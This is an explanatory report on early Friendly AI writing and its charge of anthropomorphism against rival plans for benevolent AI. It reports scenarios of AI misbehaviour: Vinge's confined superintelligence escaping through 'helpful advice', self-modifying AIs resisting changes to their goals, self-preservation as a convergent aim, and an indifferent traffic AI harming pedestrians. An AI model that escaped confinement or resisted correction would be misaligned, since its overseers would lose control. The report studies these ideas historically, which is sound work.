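# The charge of anthropomorphism against rival plans for benevolent AI in early Friendly AI writing

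## Proposals for benevolent superintelligence before and around 2001

Around 2000, the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the name Friendly AI to artificial intelligence that benefits humans and does not harm them, and to the project of designing it. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), the longest early treatment of the subject, applies the term to systems able to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and to anything more capable. "Friendly" with a capital F is a technical term for a machine whose outward behaviour people would roughly call friendly. It does not specify how the machine works internally or imply that the machine copies the human instincts for friendship.

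Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits to something that is not human. In the debate over Friendly AI, it more narrowly means expecting human motives in a machine without a reason to expect them. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit, brought this charge against most other ideas of the time for making powerful machines benevolent. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introductory article from the Institute, says that humans assume other minds work as theirs do because they have so far dealt only with other humans. On this account, a designer who expects human vices in a machine will guard against the wrong malfunctions, and one who expects human virtues will not build them in.

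### Superintelligence and the first machine's motives

A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human one. The argument that machines might quickly reach that level goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" able to outdo any person at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is one of those tasks, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

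The version best known to the transhumanists of the 1990s came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) quoted Good's passage and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge thought such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence "the Singularity", a point past which existing models of the future stop working. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

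Vinge doubted that anyone could prevent superhuman intelligence. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against it would only ensure that somebody else got there first. He also doubted that anyone could confine such an intelligence. He thought a prisoner kept in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly could surely, over some years of the prisoner's own time, come up with "helpful advice" that would also lead to escape. This was the easier case, which he called weak superhumanity, of a human-like mind running fast. Strong superhumanity would differ in kind, as a human mind differs from a dog's, which might never reach a single human insight in a thousand years of thinking at any speed.

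If people can neither prevent such a machine nor confine it, the outcome depends heavily on its initial dispositions. Vinge compared the Singularity to an avalanche that small things can trigger. He thought people were still free to set the initial conditions, but admitted that the right nudge might not be clear.

Yudkowsky put the same worry in more definite engineering terms. He expected superintelligence to grow out of a seed AI, an AI designed to improve its own code and therefore likely to far surpass its first version. In *Creating Friendly AI* he listed several reasons this growth could be very fast by human standards, including self-improvement, added hardware, and the speed of transistors compared with neurons. He concluded that a solution must not depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because it would fail once the AI grew. He also thought it cautious to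 assume that nobody will be able to restrain the AI by force.

The first such machine mattered most, because a system that improved itself at that pace could be too far ahead to catch before anyone finished a second one. Correcting it later would also be difficult. The Institute pointed out in *What is Friendly AI?* that a self-modifying AI with absolute goals would resist changes to those goals, since it would then do less of what it currently aimed at.

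The Institute believed that true AI was possible within ten years and conceded that this was not a cautious estimate. It argued that predicting AI in thirty years is conservative for a futurist, but that the conservative course for someone responsible for making AI safe is to assume that the safety work has to be ready in five.

### The mailing lists and the Singularity Institute

Few people took all this seriously, and those who did talked mostly by email. Many of them read the Extropians list, a forum for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to move past the biological limits of the human body and mind. Yudkowsky (1996), then seventeen, announced an essay called "Staring Into The Singularity" there on 18 November 1996, in a post headed *Sites*. The essay's "Interim Meaning of Life" was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible.

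Yudkowsky credited Vinge with setting him on this course. In another post to the list, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he described borrowing Vinge's story "True Names" from the library, reaching a sentence on page 47 about history passing beyond human understanding, and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life. The journalist Declan McCullagh later wrote that this happened when Yudkowsky was eleven. In the post, Yudkowsky dates it to a few months before "Staring Into The Singularity", which would make it 1996 and fits his later recollections better.

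Enthusiasts of this sort called themselves Singularitarians. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky defined a Singularitarian as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence through technology is desirable and who works to that end. He also ran his own mailing list, SL4 (short for "Shock Level 4"), for readers who were no longer shocked by talk of superintelligence. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with Sabine Atkins and Brian Atkins, who supplied the starting money.

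*Creating Friendly AI* began in September 2000 as what Yudkowsky thought would be a small offshoot of a longer paper on how to program a transhuman AI. It took eight months. The draft he circulated for comment on 18 April 2001, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), was 740 kilobytes, more than twice the length of the rest of the original paper. About a tenth of the draft was a chapter called "Beyond anthropomorphism". One of its sections was titled "Anthropomorphic political rebellion is just plain silly", which he changed to "is Absurdity" for version 1.0, launched on 15 June 2001.

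The draft got a cool reception outside the circle. For *Making HAL Your Pal*, a Wired article, McCullagh (2001) asked academics for their opinion the day after the draft appeared. One well-known researcher, whom he did not name, called it "worthless speculation" and asked to hear back when there was running code. Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, was more polite. He thought it was so hard to make a machine reasonably intelligent at all that making it friendly would be easy by comparison. The response inside the circle was warmer, and the finished document opens with praise from Ben Goertzel, then technical head of the AI company Webmind, and K. Eric Drexler, best known for his writing on nanotechnology.

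### Four kinds of rival proposal

Long before Yudkowsky wrote, people had put forward benevolence proposals, which are schemes for making a very capable machine treat humans well. The ones relevant to this report fall into four kinds.

- Imposed rules. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from his stories of the 1940s, forbid a robot to harm a human being, oblige it to obey orders, and tell it to protect itself, with each law giving way to the ones before it. "Asimov Laws" became shorthand for any fixed rules of conduct that designers impose on a machine.
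- Good treatment returned. Vinge reported in 1993 that Good had once proposed a "Meta-Golden Rule": "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors."
- Built-in love. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed in 2001 that designers give intelligent machines emotional values rooted in the happiness of humans.
- Upbringing or descent. On this view machines are humanity's children, who will pick up kindness from those who raise them or carry it on as heirs. The roboticist Hans Moravec supplied the best-known image for it with the title of his 1988 book, *Mind Children*.

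In the preface to *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky made his own classification, of stories and speculation about AI rather than technical schemes. He wrote that some people think of AIs as enemies, and worry about how to enslave them and whether they will revolt. Others think of them as allies, and weigh mutual interests against the chance of betrayal. Still others think of them as comrades, and wonder whether affection will last. These attitudes correspond fairly well to rules, good treatment and love, but his list doesn't include children. He traced all of these stories to human social instincts, and from there to how those instincts evolved.

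Authors did not keep neatly to one kind of proposal. Vinge, for example, treated Asimov's Laws as another form of confinement and rejected them because rules strict enough to be safe would produce a less able machine, so competitors would favour unrestricted and more dangerous models. Yet he called the Asimov dream wonderful, and pictured a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities. He also found Good's rule wonderful, though he granted that most of his friends did not believe in it and that its payoff was hard to state in game-theoretic terms.

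The best outcome Vinge could imagine was that humans would become their own successors by enlarging their minds with computers, which he called intelligence amplification. Their knowledge of their roots would temper any injustice that followed. He had hoped this path would be clearly safer than building an AI, but admitted that it was not. Humans, he wrote, carry "millions of years of evolutionary baggage" that makes them see competition in a deadly light, and a creature built from scratch might be much more benign than "one with a kernel based on fang and talon". Vinge thus suggested, eight years before *Creating Friendly AI*, that human aggression has an evolutionary source and that a machine might not share it, but he did not develop the idea.

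### Yudkowsky's own earlier view

In the late 1990s Yudkowsky held none of these four positions. He saw no need for a proposal because he expected a superintelligence to work out what was right by itself and then do it. He recounted this in a series of blog essays in September 2008, which the site Read the Sequences has since collected in slightly edited form.

In *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008), Yudkowsky recalled that when he met the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996, people objected that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person. He thought this was mere denial, because he had used his intelligence to put together his own code of ethics, and nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard puzzle about whether to cooperate, to a chimpanzee. He concluded that superintelligence must mean "supermorality".

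By 1997 he had a more elaborate argument, which he reconstructed in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). Suppose that life has no meaning, so that every outcome has a value of zero. Then that possibility makes no difference to any decision. If p is the probability that life does have a meaning, and V(a) is the value of an act a in that case, the expected value of the act is

p × V(a) + (1 − p) × 0,

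and as long as p is above zero, the ranking of acts is the same whatever p may be. One can therefore always act as if life has a meaning. Humans have argued for millennia about what the meaning is, so finding it is probably beyond them, and they need a superintelligence to find it. Building one is therefore the right thing to do. Anyone who protested that it would wipe out humanity had to be claiming either that wiping out humanity was right, or that nothing was right, and in the second case there could be nothing wrong with building it.

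In 2008, Yudkowsky thought this argument was wrong in many ways. It doesn't depend on the value being zero. If the value were 100, the term would still drop out, so the argument would also require ignoring a world where everything is equally meaningful. The deeper fault was that he had assumed, without noticing, that what people mean by "right" is the same as a logic that would compel any mind to act on it.

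The change began in 2000 with what seemed a small flaw. According to *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), it occurred to Yudkowsky that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. Brian Atkins, who was funding the Institute, would probably be one of them. Such people would also have a motive to back a rival project that respected their preference. Yudkowsky therefore set out to specify a fallback morality in case superintelligences did not derive their own motives from pure logic. For the first time, he had to think about what it would take to write a morality into a machine. This soon became his full-time work, as he recalled in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*.

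He wrote all of this from memory at least eight years later, and said he could not stand to reread his old writing and was unsure of the order of events. But the surviving material from the period supports his account on the main point. In an early essay quoted by McCullagh, he declared that his first allegiance was to the Singularity and that "if it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them".

Yudkowsky's conversion was also unfinished when *Creating Friendly AI* came out in 2001. He wrote in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) that he still recommended Friendly AI that year as something to do just to be sure, and did not think he knew whether a superintelligence could really fill the universe with something as pointless as paperclips. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he compared himself at the time to a teenager without a seat belt who does not really believe in car accidents. In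 late 2002 he finally looked back at his 1997 design and concluded that it would have exterminated humanity and turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools with no purpose to serve, such as computers without programs to run.

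## The general argument that machines lack human motives by default

Yudkowsky's objections to particular proposals all draw on one general argument, which he made in the chapter of *Creating Friendly AI* called "Beyond Anthropomorphism". He spread its steps over several examples and imagined dialogues. Put in order, they are:

1. Human reactions such as hitting back, resenting an insult or favouring oneself are complex functional adaptations. Each consists of many interacting parts, which natural selection built up because they served a function.
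2. A complex functional adaptation comes only from the selection pressures that produced it, or from a designer who deliberately builds it.
3. An AI that programmers engineer has no ancestors that went through those pressures, and its programmers have normally not set out to copy the results.
4. Such an AI therefore lacks these reactions unless someone puts them in.

His own short version was that "complex functional adaptations don't materialize in source code", any more than pizzas start growing on palm trees.

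The conclusion concerns only what a machine lacks at the start. An AI might still hit someone if that served one of its goals. The absence of malice doesn't make it safe, either. Yudkowsky imagined a traffic-control AI that cares only about traffic and starts running over pedestrians to raise average speeds. It has no grudge against pedestrians and has never considered that running them over is bad.

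### Where complex traits come from

The first two premises come from evolutionary psychology, which explains features of the mind as products of natural selection. Yudkowsky relied on one of the field's founding statements, *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1992). Tooby and Cosmides argued against what they called the Standard Social Science Model, according to which people are born with little more than a general ability to learn and culture supplies the specific content of their minds. They held that the mind instead contains many specialised mechanisms, for tasks such as choosing a mate, learning a language or caring for kin. The dispute matters for AI because, if culture supplied human motives, a machine with a general ability to learn might pick them up in the same way.

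Tooby and Cosmides start from the fact that most random changes to a working organism do harm. A few help it to reproduce, and those spread. Over many generations the helpful changes accumulate into parts that work together, such as the cornea, iris, lens and retina of the eye. Chance can also spread a useless mutation through a species, but it does so regardless of function, so a run of such accidents is extremely unlikely to assemble an eye. They concluded that selection is the only known natural source of complex functional organisation in wild organisms. Yudkowsky's second premise extends this to software by adding deliberate design as the other possible source.

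He also took from them the idea that organisms are "adaptation-executers" and do not aim at reproduction as such. People have goals like staying warm or protecting a child, and no part of the mind calculates how many descendants each act will bring. Yudkowsky imagined a simple evolved adding machine in a world where reaching the number 67 helps it to reproduce. Its ancestors acquired separate reflexes to add 4 to 63, 5 to 62, and 7 to 60. None acquired the right reflex for 61, so at 61 the machine may add 8 and miss, which would baffle anyone who thought it was trying to reach 67. In the same way, a person who hits back is executing a reaction that helped distant ancestors, whether or not it helps now. The reaction is separate from the reason it evolved, so a machine could understand the reason without having the reaction.

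Selection also makes complex adaptations nearly universal within a species. Yudkowsky (2006) gave the arithmetic in a draft of "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a book chapter that came out in 2008. Suppose an adaptation needs ten genes, and half the population carries each one, independently of the others. The share of organisms with the complete set is then

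(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024.

Even if nine in ten members of a species carried each of the ten genes an adaptation needs, only about 35 per cent would have all ten, and sexual reproduction reshuffles the genes in every generation. A gene that is useful only in combination with another gives no significant advantage until the other is common, so the parts have to become common one after another. This is why robins all have wings, though some may have smoother feathers than others.

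The evidence for the first premise is stronger for some traits than for others. Tooby and Cosmides drew most of theirs from vision and language, and admitted that it was hard to say how well other mental adaptations compared, because researchers had studied so few of them in this way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* lists untestability and storytelling among the standard objections to the field. But much of the dispute is about how specialised the evolved mechanisms are, and Yudkowsky could concede some of this. His argument requires only the weaker claim that human reactions depend on a good deal of inherited structure that an AI does not have.

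### Why human instinct misleads

The Institute's introductory article attributed anthropomorphism to people's lack of experience with nonhuman minds. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky traced it further back, to automatic assumptions about other minds. Humans evolved these assumptions when no other intelligent beings were around, and nothing in them indicates where they stop applying.

Conscious reasoning then often makes matters worse. People build personal philosophies on top of their instincts, so someone who thinks romantic love is the meaning of life will quickly find reasons why every AI must fall in love. Yudkowsky noticed that almost everyone agrees in the abstract that AIs will be alien but is still shocked by any specific example. He advised readers to picture an alien AI clearly before deciding whether the first AIs would be humanlike.

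### The AI punched in the nose

Yudkowsky used retaliation as an example. A person who is punched in the nose gets a rush of adrenaline, clenches their fists, and has to make an effort not to punch back. He argued that a young AI's only automatic response would be to shift its attention to the unexpected bad event. The AI would then think about how to prevent it from happening again.

He wrote out the chain of causes that ends in the damage. An unknown motive makes the attacker want to damage the AI, decide to punch it, and aim a fist at a certain spot. The AI's nose is in the way, so the fist hits it. The AI can try to break this chain at any link it understands. An infant AI knows nothing about other minds, so it can only move its nose, and it resolves not to stand there next time. A somewhat older AI realises that the fist would follow the nose, and looks further back along the chain.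 It might ask the attacker whether the punch was necessary, and whether the AI ought to be punching itself in the nose every so often. After a programmer has explained that there is no good reason for the punch, the AI might politely ask the attacker to stop wanting AIs to have been punched.

At no stage does hitting back suggest itself. Taken in isolation, a punch merely damages a human, and the AI has no cause to want that. To arrive at retaliation unaided it would have to understand at least the following:

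- The attacker acted on purpose and meant to do damage.
- The target was "the AI", as opposed to some part of it or the work it does.
- Two parties can be opposed to each other in general, so that each has reason to block whatever the other wants.
- People are less likely to hit someone they expect to hit back.

The second of these comes so naturally to humans that they don't notice the step. Yudkowsky returned to the traffic AI to illustrate it. Suppose the AI needs 512 gigabytes of memory to model the city's traffic, and someone who hates it removes one gigabyte. The AI can see that this interferes with its modelling and therefore with its work. But it has many goals about its own inner workings and others about the streets, and no special reason to sort them into "me" and "not me". It could as easily conclude that the attacker dislikes memory chips or wants more congestion.

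The AI might get the idea of opposition from chess, where whatever is good for one player is bad for the other. It would be harder for the AI to see that it and the attacker stand in a similar relation. The idea of punching back might come from Tit for Tat, a strategy studied by Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The AI would still have to work out whether a punch would do any good, and Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't, because the onlookers would demand the machine's destruction. A Friendly AI would also count harm to an unconsenting human as bad in itself. In a footnote, he suggested that one of the programmers punch the attacker once the crowd has seen that the AI is too Friendly to retaliate.

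Yudkowsky did not expect any real AI to start from such ignorance. A seed AI would have read much of the Internet and met thousands of hints that humans hit back. In another footnote he called it a real possibility that a fairly stupid AI would simply retrieve "punch back" from its memories of human literature. But he added that an AI with so little sense of context might just as well try to strangle the attacker, or burst into tears and complain of not being loved. This supports his first premise by showing how much machinery the human response involves. People usually hit back only as hard as others will accept, and other instincts help restrain them. The footnote also shows he had noticed that a machine might pick up human reactions without anyone designing them, although in 2001 he treated this as a curiosity.

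### Why a useful reaction need not become an instinct

If the AI did decide to retaliate, retaliation would be a subgoal, which an agent wants only because it serves another goal. A supergoal is one the agent wants for its own sake. The AI would feel no need to retaliate and would stop as soon as retaliation no longer served its supergoals, whereas an angry person may carry on even when it does them great harm.

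Yudkowsky reported that he kept having the same conversation. He would explain that an AI has no instinct for whatever human behaviour was under discussion. The other person would answer that the behaviour is useful, so the AI will discover it anyway. They would add that instincts are faster than reasoning, so an AI able to rewrite its own code will turn the behaviour into an instinct. The AI would then have the human motive after all, and might act on it when it shouldn't.

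Yudkowsky agreed that a seed AI could give itself an instinct for retaliation, but denied that it would want to. Humans have the instinct partly because nothing else could have evolved. It is much older than general intelligence, and genes cannot store abstract knowledge such as why hitting back deters people. The brain's hundred trillion or so connections work in parallel, but each operates only about two hundred times a second, so a person in a fight has no time for a long chain of reasoning and needs the response ready beforehand. Yudkowsky contrasted this with an AI running on thirty-two processors at two billion steps a second each. After the first punch, the AI might have a long talk with its programmers about evolutionary psychology. After the second, it could retrace the reasoning in a tenth or a hundredth of a second.

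He guessed that a built-in instinct would start the response perhaps 0.01 per cent faster, or at best 1 per cent. Against this the AI must set the occasions on which the instinct would fire although its reasons, had it consulted them, would have told it not to. If s is the value of the time saved on an average occasion, q is the share of occasions on which the instinct misfires, and L is the average loss from a misfire, the change is worth making only if

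s > q × L.

With s close to zero, even a rare mistake is enough to rule out the instinct if the mistake is serious. The AI also makes this calculation with its current goals, before adopting the instinct. Yudkowsky could therefore use the objection to support his own position. The instinct is frightening because it ignores context, and the more it ignores context, the more reason a Friendly AI has not to adopt it.

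This is a good answer to the objection as he stated it, but it only covers a mind that changes itself deliberately and can foresee the effects. A system that forms habits as it learns might acquire an automatic reaction it never chose. His hardware comparison is also dated. The neural networks behind current AI systems do an enormous amount of work in parallel and rely heavily on responses stored during training, so in this respect they are closer to his description of the brain than of the computer.

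### Selfishness as something added

Yudkowsky used the same reasoning to reach the claim he called the foundation stone of Friendly AI. Humans have what he called an observer-centred goal system, meaning that each person's goals are organised around their own welfare. By his account, all humans have goals of much the same structure, written with the variable "I", which each person replaces with their own name. He attributed this to selection, which has acted mainly on individuals since the first competing clumps of chemicals. On this view, even kindness to children, relatives and trading partners evolved because it helped to spread the genes of the individual who showed it.

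To illustrate a mind without such a centre, he described someone pointing straight at a young AI and saying "Look at that!", and the AI turning round to see what is behind it. In the same way, the AI's moral picture of the world would include the humans nearby as beings whose welfare counts, but not the AI itself. A young AI would not understand a question about its own welfare, and an older one would understand the question but be no more moved by it.

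Such an AI would still have a model of itself. Much of its work to help people would depend on improving its own code, so it would need concepts for its own parts, and Yudkowsky thought it would eventually be entitled to use the word "I". But needing something is different from valuing it for its own sake. He pointed out that many of his own plans depended on his computer, but he did not regard the computer's welfare as an end in itself.

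Some people suppose that a mind must value itself because a goal system inevitably refers to itself. Yudkowsky replied that this would lead an AI to value its goal system, which is only one part of the AI. Humans, by contrast, value the whole person, which is also what reproduces. He took this as a sign that natural selection, rather than self-reference, made humans value themselves.

Yudkowsky described selfishness as "something that's added to a mind, not something that's taken away", so designers can leave it out. If every mind began selfish, they would have to suppress the selfishness, which he thought hopeless in a machine that can rewrite itself. He warned against picturing the resulting AI as a human saint, because a saint has given up interests of their own and the AI never had any.

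A common objection was that any superintelligence will maximise its own pleasure and minimise its own pain, because that is the only rational thing to do. Yudkowsky answered that pain serves several functions in humans, and that an intelligent machine can perform each of them by reasoning. If an AI crossing a room is distracted and slips on a banana skin, it can lower the priority of the process that distracted it and raise the priority of the one prompting it to look at the floor. If it has broken a toe, it can keep its weight off the fracture, since a worse break would stop it from crossing other rooms. It can do all of this without wanting pleasure for its own sake.

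A more subtle version holds that any signal of success will become the system's real goal. People call this wireheading, after experiments with electrodes in the brain's reward centres. Yudkowsky replied that an AI choosing between futures judges them by the goals it has at the time, and by that standard a future full of false success signals is a breakdown. He did not think this settled the matter, and listed wireheading among the failures designers have to prevent.

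The other objection, from economics, was that market societies outperform planned ones, so competing selfish AIs should outperform a community of AIs with shared goals. Yudkowsky thought this got the lesson of capitalism backwards. Markets work well for humans because humans are already selfish, and any system for getting them to cooperate has to take that into account. Friendly AIs could trade, compete or give most of the resources to the best thinkers whenever this served their common goals, and they could also use arrangements that selfish agents would never accept. He added that even a builder who was sure that selfish AIs are more efficient should give up that efficiency, because a selfish AI would be too dangerous to everyone else.

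### If people evolve their AIs

The third premise assumes that programmers engineer the AI. Some of Yudkowsky's critics said that nobody could build one except by an evolutionary process, which would bring back the human instincts. He replied that he did not plan to evolve a seed AI, and that even an evolved AI would acquire a given human trait only if its makers reproduced the specific pressures behind it.

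Directed evolution need not produce selfishness. A programmer can test each candidate design, keep the best performers and vary them. Suppose the first generation consists of Friendly AIs that try to pass the test because doing so serves their larger Friendly purpose. A selfish variant would behave in the same way, so it would gain no advantage. Yudkowsky then considered a worse case, in which goals mutate at random and selection favours whichever design reaches its answer in the fewest steps. He expected this to produce an AI whose supergoal was to solve whatever problem it was given. Such an AI would no longer be Friendly, though it would still lack human selfishness.

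He treated self-favouring beliefs separately. Suppose four equally able people in a tribe of hunter-gatherers all want to be chief. The first says openly that he wants the perks. The second wants to serve the tribe, and says truthfully that she will do about as well as anyone else. The third also wants to serve, and sincerely but wrongly believes that he will do far better than the others. The fourth wants the perks and lies about both her motives and her abilities. Nobody has a reason to support the first, the second has nothing special to promise, and people are good at spotting liars like the fourth. The third wins because he can make large promises in complete honesty. Over time, selection favours people who overestimate themselves without knowing it. To reproduce this in a population of AIs, someone would need to supply three conditions:

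- social situations, in which the AIs can both compete and cooperate;
- political situations, in which they can lie or tell the truth;
- something like a face, which gives away how strongly a speaker believes a statement and is hard to fake.

Yudkowsky thought that this could not happen by accident, and that to do it deliberately would be extraordinarily reckless.

The three conditions apply to biased beliefs, but selfish goals can arise under much weaker conditions. Yudkowsky wrote that an observer focus is, for evolution, the simplest mechanism and the first to present itself. His reply also deals only with evolution in which a programmer sets the test. Tooby and Cosmides noted that natural selection applies to anything that reproduces with heritable changes, and they gave "self-reproducing robots" as an example. If AIs copied themselves with variations and competed for computers to run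 on, selection would favour the variants that were best at getting themselves copied, whatever their makers had intended. This is consistent with the premise that complex traits come from selection or design, but it would mean that the descendants of an AI without selfish goals could still acquire them. Those goals would fit the AIs' own circumstances, so there is no reason to expect them to include human resentment or vanity.

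Complex motives may also have sources other than evolution and deliberate design. In his 2006 draft, Yudkowsky worried about researchers who pile up algorithms that work until they have an intelligent machine, without deeply understanding how the whole system operates. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a much later book he wrote with Nate Soares, goes further. Its page *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* describes an AI that does strange things nobody asked for as a complex consequence of its training. On this account, training can give a machine motives that no programmer chose. These motives may be quite unlike human ones, but the second premise, as stated in 2001, does not allow for them.

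### Motives too simple for the argument

The argument depends on human motives being complex. A trait with dozens of coordinated parts will not appear in a program by accident, but a simple one might. Yudkowsky said he chose retaliation as his example because it was easy to explain and representative of the general case, but he did not check this by going through human motives one at a time.

Selfishness is an awkward case for this argument. Human selfishness is complex, because people's other instincts limit it and keep most of them from becoming a threat to those around them. Yudkowsky doubted that even the best evolutionary psychologists knew enough to reproduce it. But a goal system that values only itself is very simple, and one programming mistake could conceivably produce it. When people proposed making AIs selfish, he objected that the result would be selfish in the way that a bacterium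 is. He conceded that a malfunction is more likely to make an AI value some part of its own mind than, say, a particular tadpole in a puddle, though he did not think the malfunction any more likely to persist. The claim that selfishness is an addition therefore rests on the absence of anything that pushes an AI towards it, rather than on its complexity, and that absence has to be checked for each way of building an AI.

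By-products raise a different difficulty. Tooby and Cosmides accepted that organisms have some traits that selection never favoured for their own sake, which arose by chance or as side effects of other traits. If some human motive is a side effect of general intelligence, then any other general intelligence might have it too, even without a similar evolutionary history or anyone adding it. Curiosity is a candidate, since it's hard to imagine a mind that learns about everything and is never drawn to what it doesn't know. Some behaviour, such as staying in operation, is also useful for almost any goal, so very different agents would adopt it as a means. This claim, now called instrumental convergence, is compatible with everything Yudkowsky said about instincts.

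The argument is therefore strongest for complex social emotions such as vengefulness, jealousy or wounded pride, and much weaker for simple self-concern and for any motive that might come with intelligence itself.

### The restatement in "Global Risk"

The 2008 chapter makes the same case in a different order. In the 2006 draft, Yudkowsky began with the psychology of the person making the prediction, and he now cited an experiment by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil. When asked about God, their subjects firmly said that God can be in many places and attend to many things at once. They then heard stories in which, for example, God saves people from drowning, but when they retold the stories or answered questions about them, they described God as being in one place and doing one thing at a time. Another group heard the same stories about a supercomputer called Uncomp, whose sensors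 covered every square centimetre of the earth. These subjects made the same kind of mistake, though significantly less often.

Yudkowsky concluded that people picture an AI as humanlike even when they consciously believe it isn't. The experiment partly supports this conclusion. It tested whether people imagine a machine as having human limits on where it can be and what it can attend to, but not whether they expect it to feel resentment or gratitude.

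Yudkowsky illustrated the point about motives with old science-fiction magazines, whose covers sometimes showed a giant insect-like alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. He suggested that the artist saw the woman as simply attractive, as if attractiveness were a property of hers that didn't depend on the viewer, and never reasoned that all minds have similar desires. When someone points out that a giant insect would presumably prefer other giant insects, the artist may reply that an advanced alien will see how much nicer soft skin is and re-engineer itself to like it. But an alien that likes hard shells has no reason to want to like soft skin. Yudkowsky called the artist's reply a fallacy at one remove. It closely resembles the argument that an AI will give itself a human instinct because the instinct is useful. His general explanation for why people find such arguments convincing was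 that they start from the humanlike picture and look for neutral-sounding reasoning that leads to it.

The chapter also argues from a map of all possible minds, rather than from a single engineered AI as in 2001. Humans occupy a tiny circle on this map, inside a slightly larger one for all biological life, and the rest is open to AI. Two AI designs, he wrote, might resemble each other less than a human resembles a petunia. We can therefore infer almost nothing about what a machine will want from the word "intelligence", and have to base any prediction on the machine's particular design. He compared this to civil engineering, where engineers can design a particular bridge that they know will bear thirty tons, even though nobody can say whether an arbitrary structure would.

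The size of the map of possible designs shows that a machine need not be like a human, but not how likely a resemblance is, because people will not pick designs from the map at random. The philosopher Colin Allen made a related point in his reply to a later chapter, Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012). He wrote that engineers never begin with only a target in mind. Like evolution, they modify inherited designs, testing and refining them as they go. If so, how much of the human pattern an AI contains will depend on what its builders started from.

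## Rebellion and the resentment of rules

Stories about machines that turn on their makers usually combine two assumptions. One is that the machine has a prior will, meaning aims of its own that it would follow if people stopped giving it instructions. The other is that it resents constraint, so that being given orders is enough to make it hostile. Humans often have both traits, which makes the two easy to confuse, but each can occur without the other. An employee may want to go home early without resenting the manager who says no, and a teenager who was about to tidy a room may refuse once a parent orders it.

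The two assumptions lead to opposite proposals. Designers who expect the machine to have a will opposed to humanity's try to restrain it with rules, and add more safeguards in case the rules fail. Those who expect it to resent rules worry that the rules themselves are the danger, and may suggest leaving the machine free so that it has no cause to hate anyone.

### Rebellion as tribal politics

Yudkowsky gave political rebellion only two paragraphs in *Creating Friendly AI*, because he thought his discussion of the AI punched in the nose had already settled it. For millions of years, he wrote, tribal politics strongly influenced who got food and the best mates. People therefore evolved emotions that lead them to notice and resent exploitation, resent low rank, and try to overthrow the chief when they get the chance. He then corrected "overthrow" to "replace", which fits the evolutionary account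 better because a rebel gains most by taking the chief's position.

His general argument implies that a program will not contain any of this unless someone puts it there. An AI could still act in ways people would call hostile, but he objected to the word "rebellion" because it suggests a hidden, burning resentment. He guaranteed that even an AI trying to exterminate humanity would not make speeches about humans having had their day, like the dinosaurs. He had in mind films such as *The Matrix*, which he thought excellent apart from its unrealistic AI minds.

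Yudkowsky answered the idea of a prior will in the frequently asked questions at the end of the document. One asks whether AIs will decide to serve their own goals instead of humanity's. "What goals?" he replied. "Where would these goals come from?" He wanted Friendliness to be what the AI desires, whereas the question presupposes that it is a set of commands laid over the AI's real desires. He compared this with his own altruism, which he said nobody was forcing on him.

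*What is Friendly AI?*, the Institute's introductory article, explains the same mistake more fully. Humans are born with a nature, so anyone who deals with them has to deal with that nature. Fiction writers assume the same of machines and ask how humanity can cope with a machine's existing nature, when the designer's task is to create that nature. A designer who tries to force good behaviour on an AI is therefore trying to overcome resistance that isn't there. But the article also warns against the opposite error of thinking that, because nothing resists, a designer can specify any goals at all and walk away.

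That warning also applies to the proposal to leave the machine free. A freed prisoner goes back to plans he had before prison, but a machine without a prior will has only the goals it was built with, and removing the rules doesn't change them. Yudkowsky's traffic-control AI, which runs over pedestrians to raise average speeds, is already free in the sense that no rule restrains it, and it resents nobody. Freedom would protect people from resentment, which Yudkowsky thought an engineered AI would not have, but it would not change the AI's indifference to pedestrians.

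Yudkowsky hoped for an AI that would eventually be independent of its programmers rather than their servant, and would give their requests no more weight than anyone else's. He ended his discussion with a passage from Terry Pratchett's novel *Feet of Clay*, in which a golem, a clay figure that obeys written words, learns that it now owns itself. The words in its head explode, and it immediately feels responsible for the whole universe. Programmers would have to build such a response into an AI.

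### Djinns and golems

Yudkowsky used the term "adversarial attitude" for the habit of treating an AI as an opponent whose will must be suppressed. This attitude makes designers fear the AI's growing intelligence and its ability to understand its own goals, although he hoped both would help keep the AI Friendly. It also draws their attention to the failures they would expect of a human and away from more probable ones.

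He illustrated this with old tales about wishes. In one kind, a djinn or devil must obey the exact words of an order but resents being ordered about, so it chooses a reading that suits itself. Someone who asks for renewed youth becomes an infant, and someone who asks for a long life becomes a Galápagos tortoise. In the other kind, a golem digs a ditch ten miles long, or polishes the dishes until they are paper-thin, because nobody told it when to stop and it does not understand what the task was for.

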